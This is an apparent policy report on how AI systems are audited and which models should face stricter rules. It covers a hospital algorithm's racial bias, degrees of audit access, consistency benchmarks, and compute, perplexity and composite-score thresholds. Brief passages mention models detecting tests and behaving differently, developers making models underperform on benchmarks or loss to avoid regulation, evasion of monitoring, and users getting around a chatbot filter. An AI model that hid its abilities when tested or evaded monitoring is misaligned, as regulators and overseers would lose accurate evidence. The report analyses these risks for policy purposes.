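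|---|---|---|
| Average yearly cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average yearly cost, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic illnesses, at the threshold for automatic selection | 4.8 | 3.8 |

At that threshold, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients, as well as more severe diabetes and higher blood pressure. The cause was that the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Poverty, lower trust in doctors and doctors' own behaviour may contribute to this spending gap. A model that predicts spending accurately will reproduce the gap.

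To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

### Would any standard score have caught it?

The Society of Actuaries had evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. The test lacked construct validity as a measure of medical need, so a developer could do well on it without learning of the problem.

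A cost test would even have favoured the model that did most to exclude Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, each to predict a different outcome, and looked at the 3% of patients that each one scored highest:

| What the model predicts | Share of all costs found | Share of all active chronic illnesses found | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
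| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The model that predicts illness comes last on cost. It finds the most illness, though, and nearly doubles the Black share of the group.

An impact ratio would have indicated bias against the wrong group, because it doesn't account for how ill each group is. Black patients made up 12% of the hospital's sample and 17.7% of those selected automatically, so the selection rate for White patients was about 0.63 of the rate for Black patients. Under the four-fifths rule, the tool would have looked biased against White patients.

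### What access did the researchers need?

Obermeyer and colleagues had the software's inputs and scores, knew what the developer had trained it to predict, and linked the scores to diagnoses, laboratory results and insurance claims. They got this material by working with the hospital, and had no contact with the developer until they had finished. A regulator may therefore be able to get crucial evidence from the deployer even when the developer refuses to cooperate.

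An arm's-length test with invented patients would probably have missed the fault, because invented patients have no later illnesses to compare with the software's scores.

The researchers could also check whether doctors corrected the software's mistakes. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the gap between the two figures is small enough to be chance. If the hospital had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level, the share would have been 26.9%. The hospital could truthfully have told an auditor that doctors reviewed the software's suggestions, even though their review did little to correct the mistakes.

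When the researchers contacted the developer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the developer tried a new target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Once an audit has found a fault, software can look for the same fault elsewhere. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes an automated metric, AEquity, that identified the less biased prediction target in the same case from a sample of 1,024 patients. But someone first had to supply the alternatives to cost as a target. A regulator could add such a check to its catalogue for health software, and every later product would benefit from the original audit.

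### What inputs and outputs leave out

The hospital study relied on records more than on questioning the software. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that thorough audits generally need more than a system's answers. They distinguish four kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor can examine | What this allows |
|---|---|---|
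| Black-box | Answers to the auditor's inputs | Test sets and attempts to provoke failures |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each word | A better-guided search for failures |
| White-box | The complete model | Stronger attacks, study of how the model works, and further training that may reveal hidden abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, internal test results and details of use | Tracing a fault to its source and judging the effects on people |

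A tester can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Suppose a chatbot reveals confidential data whenever a prompt contains a particular sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are a trillion possible sequences, so a tester who tries a million at random has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the right one. An auditor with the complete model can use its internal calculations to guide the search, but the search may still fail.

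Black-box tests also examine the product only as a whole. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, an outsider often can't tell whether the model learned to refuse or a separate filter blocked the answer. If a filter blocked it, the model may still give the recipe to anyone who gets around the filter. The chatbot's answers also don't show how many employees handle complaints, or whether the developer found problems in its own tests and never fixed them.

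Casper and colleagues review what each kind of access makes possible, but they don't measure how many more faults an auditor finds in the same system with deeper access. Three of the paper's authors worked for Apollo Research, which tests AI models and would benefit from greater access.

When Google lobbied the EU over the AI Act in 2021, it said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. This is often true of accuracy on a defined task, since an auditor can rarely predict from the code how many answers will be right. But it is a weak argument against examining the data or the training target when the auditor needs to know why a system fails.

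*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, and leaves open when auditors need more. It points out that this access works for any kind of system, lets the auditor repeat queries easily and carries less risk than deeper access. But it goes too far in saying that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, because a model may detect the test and behave differently, or the developer may give the auditor a special version.

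### Deeper access without handing over the model

An auditor who can see inside a system can also leak its secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest three kinds of protection. Developers could provide an interface that lets auditors run any analysis on the model without being able to copy its weights. Auditors could work in a secure room on the developer's premises or elsewhere. Contracts and laws could punish leaks, as they do in other industries with audits. The interface protects weights well, but an auditor who reads internal reports can remember their contents, so legal duties matter more for documents.

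*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) applies similar ideas to the companies that build the most advanced models. It proposes that outside auditors with secure access to confidential information check these companies' claims about safety and security, and compare their practices with relevant standards. Its four levels of assurance range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

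Publishing the level of each audit would help readers decide how much weight to give an audit that found no problems. Two audits at the same level could still examine different questions, so their findings would be less comparable than benchmark scores.

### Right once or right every time?

Some failures that standard tests miss are easy to find without any special access. One is inconsistency, which an average score hides.

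*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 language models 544 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 families of four close variants, and each model tried every question six times. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. The study then calculated how often a model would answer all four variants in a family correctly four times each, for a total of 16 correct answers. On this measure, the same five models averaged 86%, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92%.

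The stricter score drops sharply when a model makes occasional mistakes. If a model gets a question right on five of its six tries, only five of the 15 ways to pick four tries avoid the mistake, so its score for that question falls from 1 to one third.

If a model that is right 97% of the time made mistakes at random, it would get all 16 answers right only 61% of the time. The leading models did better because their mistakes clustered on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest came from answers that changed between tries. Intermittent errors are harder for users to plan around, because users can learn to avoid a task that always fails.

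The strict score also widened the differences between products. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind when every answer had to be right.

These figures probably exaggerate how often models fail at simple tasks, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. Individual testers also made mistakes, answering 91% of the original questions in the final set correctly even after the researchers had dropped the questions that people found hardest.

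*Humanity's First Exam* is itself a standardised, automated test, so measuring consistency doesn't require a bespoke audit. A regulator can require repeated tries and reworded questions in the tests it already uses.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes the same case for agents. The researchers ran more than 500 tests on 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and late 2025. Accuracy rose steadily over that period, but reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call these findings preliminary, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

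One recommendation is to measure four things besides accuracy: whether an agent behaves the same way each time, whether it copes with changed conditions, whether it can tell when it is likely to fail, and how much damage its failures cause. Agents often coped well with technical faults but failed when someone reworded an instruction. An accuracy score counts a badly formatted answer and a deleted database as one failure each.

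In a simulated customer service test, another language model read the full records of the agents' actions. It found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, which the final scores did not show. Software can review many records this way, but a person who knows the business still has to decide which rules the agent must follow.

### Who decides what to test?

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other civil-society groups also commented on NIST's draft guidance for benchmarks. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) reports on a trial that tested whether several language models, when recommending homes, would steer buyers towards different areas by race. NFHA concluded that the most important decisions came at the start, when evaluators choose what to measure and why.

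NFHA scored the answers automatically, but its staff also read the raw data. They found invented information and faulty prompts that the scoring software had missed. The letter doesn't say how many of these problems they found, so it is evidence that manual checks can help, but not of how often evaluators need them.

The groups want more standard tests for fields such as housing, lending and child welfare, with results for each legally protected group. For high-stakes systems, they also want human review, trials in real settings and monitoring after release. They ask NIST to recommend what an organisation should do when a test reveals harm, because guidance on measurement alone leaves the organisation to decide.

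The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry's power, argues more broadly that audits usually examine a system's technical performance and not the company's business model. Companies can treat the procedures as a routine business expense, and large ones have helped to design the tools. Meanwhile, governments may neglect firmer measures, such as banning a use altogether. The institute also expects audits without clear standards of harm to become a formality.

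The institute cites Cathy O'Neil, who founded ORCAA, the firm that audited HireVue. She said she would never audit Facebook because its harms were too diffuse for any simple template. The institute contrasts such broad audits with inspections by regulators, like the Australian competition authority's examination of the algorithms of the travel site Trivago. Those inspectors had a specific law to enforce and could look for a violation.

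Much of this criticism applies at least as strongly to standard tests, which can't determine whether a company should sell a product at all. The claim that audits displace stricter laws is harder to establish, because nobody can observe what lawmakers would have done without audits. The EU AI Act requires assessments of some systems and bans other uses, so lawmakers can do both. The institute itself credits independent audits such as Gender Shades with building support for action against harmful AI.

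### Tailoring the test to the organisation

Organisations can also tailor assessments themselves, for instance with NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon (test, evaluation, verification and validation) framework. An organisation assesses its system using "events" and "tools" that produce data on "blocks", which relate to the concepts it wants to measure. A hospital might check a system's past predictions and interview the nurses who use them.

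A commentary in Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, welcomes the framework's flexibility but warns that some organisations will be tempted to turn it into another checklist. They could then prove they had completed every stage without understanding the results.

A tailored assessment can also repeat the mistake in the hospital software. The framework starts from the organisation's own objectives, and one aim of the care programmes was to reduce costs. A hospital that built its assessment around that aim could have tested cost predictions thoroughly without ever comparing the patients' health. An independent auditor or the patients may be more likely to question the aim.

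### How good are bespoke audits?

An auditor who checked only whether Black and White patients with the same score cost the same to treat would have found little wrong with the hospital software and could have passed it. The researchers' result depended on their decision to compare how ill those patients were.

This makes a clean report hard to interpret. Suppose that half of all tools have a serious fault, that a careful auditor finds 90% of these faults and a careless one finds 30%, and that neither reports a fault that isn't there. The chance that a tool is faulty is then 9% after a clean report from the careful auditor and 41% after one from the careless auditor. A buyer who sees two similar reports usually can't tell which auditor was careful.

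Common procedures could reduce the differences. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert et al., 2026) provides interview questions for everyone involved with a system, from its managers to the people it affects. It also includes a guide for scoring the system against good practice at each stage, from the decision to build it to monitoring after launch, along with a chart of who is responsible for what and a report template. The paper associates audits with finding fault afterwards, and calls its own process "assurance" because it can start during development and aims to improve the system.

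The researchers tried their method on a tool that labels documents for a large private company and another that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts. They found early evidence that the method could work in different organisations and identify problems particular to each system.

This evidence is thin. The research team ran both trials itself, so the trials don't show how well other auditors would use the method, and the experts gave opinions on a process they had not tested in either trial. Two cases also can't show how many faults the method misses or whether people are treated better afterwards. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they need larger and longer studies, and point out that most rival methods have no such evidence.

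A stronger study would have several auditors examine the same systems with known faults and count how many faults each auditor found. This would be expensive because each system would need several complete audits. But without such studies, regulators can't say how much more a bespoke audit finds on average than a standard test, though the hospital case shows that it can find something important.

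### Which method suits which question?

| Question | Suitable method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the system perform a defined task correctly? | Standard test | Every product can face the same items |
| Is it right every time, even when someone rewords the question? | Standard test | Software can repeat and vary questions cheaply |
| Does the system predict the right thing? | Bespoke audit | The auditor has to understand its purpose and see what happened to people |
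| Do staff notice and correct its mistakes? | Bespoke audit | The evidence is in records, interviews and observation |
| Does it cause harm that nobody expected? | Bespoke audit | A fixed test covers only what its designers thought of |
| Does it treat some groups unfairly? | Both | A test can reveal a gap, and an audit can look for its cause and any justification |
| Can people get around its safeguards? | Both | Software can repeat known attacks, but people may have to invent new ones |
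| Has a fault returned after an update? | Both | An audit finds the fault, and a standard test can then check each new version |

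## Can one number decide which AI models face stricter rules?

Most of the measures described so far inform people, such as employers comparing hiring tools or regulators choosing which systems to audit. A law can also use a measure as a trigger, so that every model above a certain figure faces stricter rules, but the measure then has to be more dependable. If a register lists a tool's accuracy as 84% when it is really 82%, the error hardly matters to most readers. But if a legal duty starts at 83%, the same error determines whether the developer has that duty, and a developer whose tool scores close to 83% has a reason to keep the score below it.

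EU law treats a hiring tool as high-risk because of its use, so the tool doesn't need a trigger. Lawmakers want triggers for general-purpose models, which have no single use and could help with tasks as different as homework and a cyberattack.

SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, contains some sensible tests for a trigger. Every year, starting by January 2027, the state's technology department must recommend whether to change the definitions that decide who is covered. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the decision is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A trigger should also track the danger lawmakers are worried about, be hard to game and cost developers little.

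### Why did lawmakers start with training compute?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to train a model. A common estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where the parameters are the weights the model uses for each token, and the tokens come from its training text. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The developer chooses both numbers before it starts, so it knows early which rules to expect. An inspector can later check the total against records of how many chips ran and for how long.

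That model would be above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations but below California's threshold of 10²⁶. The EU AI Act presumes that a model above its threshold poses systemic risk, so the developer must evaluate it and report to the AI Office. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold, but may argue that the model doesn't pose such a risk.

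California's threshold includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward). A company that crosses it must publish a transparency report when it releases the model, according to the National Law Review. If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, it must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes these as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and notes that the law doesn't prescribe a particular standard for the plan.

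*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that rules for advanced AI take similar approaches but differ in which companies and models they cover. A Michigan bill uses spending rather than compute, covering anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*.

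### Do the most capable models still use the most compute?

Compute was a reasonable stand-in for ability while developers improved their models mainly by making them bigger, but it is a much worse one now. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year used under 10²⁶ operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of these models' compute had usually been too high.

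The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that the figure includes reinforcement learning, citing a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish. Another commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that the word "most" in the statement leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, to have used more.

Under SB 53, one model above the threshold is enough to make Anthropic a "frontier developer", so it would still need a plan for catastrophic risks. But it must publish a transparency report only for models above the threshold. A developer could therefore legally release a very capable model without a report if it trained the model efficiently enough to stay below the threshold. The law would not apply at all to a developer with no model above the threshold.

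The disclosure also weakens the claim that compute is hard to dispute. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic first trained its Claude Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and lowered the guess after Kaplan's article. Outsiders who infer compute from prices and chip supplies can easily be wrong by a factor of several, enough to put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. A regulator therefore needs the developer's records. It also needs a rule about what to count, since many chips can do twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones in the same time, and California's definition counts either kind as one operation.

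Even if compute is measured perfectly, a fixed threshold corresponds to more capable models each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that developers need about six times less compute each year to reach the same ability. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two, falling below the EU's lower threshold after about 15 months. Lawmakers could divide the threshold by six every year, but the rules would then cover more models whose developers used compute inefficiently and produced nothing dangerous.

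California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). This gap is awkward for a law whose main purpose is to collect evidence, because the state learns least about the models its threshold excludes. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while the government verifies what they report, and treats the choice of which companies to cover as one that will shape the state's approach for years.

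### What does perplexity measure?

OpenAI has proposed a different number, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards required before each step up. The measure they suggested came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), who had argued eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use it to compare their models.

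A language model starts its training by predicting the next token in a huge amount of text, a stage called pretraining. To test it, the developer shows it new text and records the probability that it gave to each token that actually came next. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n).

Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. Their product is 0.01, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 1/0.01, or about 3.2. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means better predictions. Researchers usually report its natural logarithm, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss, which is 1.15 here.

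*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that OpenAI put GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. These differences are larger than they look because they apply to every token. If two models use the same tokens, a gap of 0.23 means the better model gives a 1,000-token file a probability about 10¹⁰⁰ times higher.

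Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute because it improves when a developer finds a more efficient way to pretrain. Staff at METR welcomed it partly for this reason. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes one who thought it was a much better guide than compute alone, and another, Ajeya Cotra, who called it a natural metric to set limits around.

Comparing models from different companies is harder because their tokenisers, the software that cuts text into tokens, can cut the same text differently. Suppose a second model also gives the whole text in the example a probability of 0.01, but its tokeniser cuts the text into six tokens, so its perplexity is the sixth root of 100, or about 2.2. The two models predicted the text equally well, yet the second looks much better. For this reason, the notes *Perplexity of a probability distribution* warn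 against comparing models with different vocabularies. A regulator could fix the problem by dividing each model's total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. If the text has 20 characters, both models have a loss of 0.23 per character.

Choosing the text is harder. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* that OpenAI used its own internal source code. Other companies' models are unlikely to have trained on that code, but nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the test. A model that predicts code well may still be mediocre at predicting medical notes. A shared, confidential text would make results comparable, but the assessor would need the probabilities from the model as it was before its later training, and companies seldom let anyone else use that version.

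*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that perplexity does not always favour the more accurate of two models, because confident mistakes raise it sharply. Suppose one model answers nine of ten yes/no questions correctly with 99% confidence, but gives the right answer to the tenth a probability of only 0.1%. Its perplexity is 2.0. A second model that answers only eight correctly, but is 80% confident in all ten answers, has a lower, and therefore better, perplexity of 1.6. Averaging over a large and varied text should make such reversals less common.

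### What does Anthropic object to?

Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own figures, but listed three drawbacks of using it as a limit. The first is that loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve problems and write working programs. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's composite measure of ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

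OpenAI's graph supports this objection. Mowshowitz reads it as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Few users would call the two models equally capable. Loss has fallen quickly again since GPT-5.3, so it may track progress better now, but a regulator can't know in advance which stage of training will produce the next big improvement.

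Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily worsen the loss on purpose, to make its model look weak and stay below a limit. It could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss rises but the finished model is just as capable. For example, it might hold back text that resembles the test until after the official measurement. Keeping the test text secret gives little protection against this. A regulator that also knew the training compute could question a loss far worse than a run of that size normally produces, but smaller distortions would pass as ordinary variation.

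Finally, a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this training and says evidence links faulty ones to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that companies could use a pause to find better training methods, and so move faster once it ended.

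OpenAI does not appear to have answered Kaplan publicly yet. Its original proposal addresses part of his criticism, because Pachocki wanted common limits based on loss "and other measurements", with each company holding back until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan also wants to keep loss, but would add the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The two companies therefore disagree more about how much should depend on perplexity than about whether to measure it. Neither company is neutral, because the limit would apply to both.

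### Could a combined benchmark score do better?

The figures of 127 and 149 come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), explains how to compare models that took different tests. It treats each score as the result of the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty. In a simplified form,

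expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(difficulty − ability)).

Suppose model X scores 73% on a benchmark of difficulty 2, and model Y scores 50% on one of difficulty 4. The formula gives X an ability of 3 and Y an ability of 4, so Y is the stronger model despite its lower score. The scores of models tested on both benchmarks show how much harder the second one is. The real index also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and uses a different scale for the results.

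This kind of score covers the finished model, including what it learned from reinforcement learning, but it is available only after the developer has trained the model. It also has a margin of error, which matters a great deal near a threshold. In figures from Epoch AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6, with a 90% interval from 142.6 to 147.3. If strict rules began at 145, nobody could say with confidence whether they applied to this model. The interval is about 4.7 points wide, and the best score has been rising by 14 points a year, so the interval equals about four months of progress.

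The score also depends on who calculates it. Epoch gives o3 a score of 147.1, with an interval that ends at 148.5, just below Anthropic's 149. Anthropic's version includes internal benchmarks, according to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, so the two scores may differ. A law would have to specify the benchmarks and replace them as models outgrow them, without accidentally moving the threshold.

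Developers can also manipulate their scores on an index. Epoch AI warns that some optimise their models for particular benchmarks, and it limits the effect by running its own tests and requiring at least four results for each model. These steps guard against inflated scores, but a developer trying to avoid stricter rules would want a low score and could train its model to do badly on recognisable test questions. The index also measures general ability, so a small model built for biology could be dangerous and still score far below any likely threshold.

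### What if a regulator decides case by case?

A regulator can consider all of these numbers along with other facts, such as how many people use a model and what went wrong in earlier versions. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can already decide that a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations has systemic risk, after considering factors that include its benchmark results, training data and number of users. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to such a model.

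A regulator's judgement is harder to game than a formula because developers don't know exactly what will determine the decision, but this also means they can't plan for it. A company may learn that its model faces stricter rules only after paying to develop it, and may suspect that the regulator would have treated a rival more leniently. The regulator also needs experts, access to the model and enough confidence to defend its decision in court.

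California may move in this direction. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, with independent testing during training and after release. They would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. If these were adopted, the state would still have to define what counts as an AI company and how much testing a small one needs. It could not examine every model closely, so it would also need a quick way to choose which to examine first.

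### How do the candidates compare?

| | When is it known? | Does it track dangerous ability? | How could a developer avoid the line? | What does it cost the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Poorly, and less well each year | Train more efficiently | Almost nothing beyond record-keeping |
| Perplexity | During pretraining | Partly, because it ignores later training | Worsen the figure on purpose, or rely more on reinforcement learning | Little computing, but outside checks need access to the early model |
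| Composite score | After training | Better, though it can miss specialised dangers | Make the model do badly on the benchmarks | The price of running several benchmarks |
| Regulator's judgement | After an investigation | Potentially best, if the regulator has the skill and evidence | Withhold evidence or lobby | Staff time, disclosure and possible delay |

Compute is the earliest measure available but the least valid, so it makes more sense for it to trigger a light duty than a heavy one. Developers whose models exceed a fairly low compute threshold could be required to notify the regulator and run a set of capability tests. The test results, or the regulator's own findings, could then trigger the stricter rules. A developer of a harmless model would lose a little time and money, and the regulator would learn about most of the powerful models before their release. It would still miss efficient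 models below the threshold unless it could also select them for review.

A law that uses several measures also has to specify how they combine. If the strict rules apply only to models that cross every threshold, a developer can avoid them by keeping its model from crossing just one. Avoiding the rules is much harder if crossing any threshold is enough, because the developer then has to keep its model from crossing all of them. A loss threshold could have caught GPT-4.5 and missed o3, while a composite-score threshold could have done the opposite. A rule triggered by either threshold would have caught both. It would also raise more false alarms, and some developers of ordinary models would have to show a regulator that an unusual result was no reason for stricter rules.
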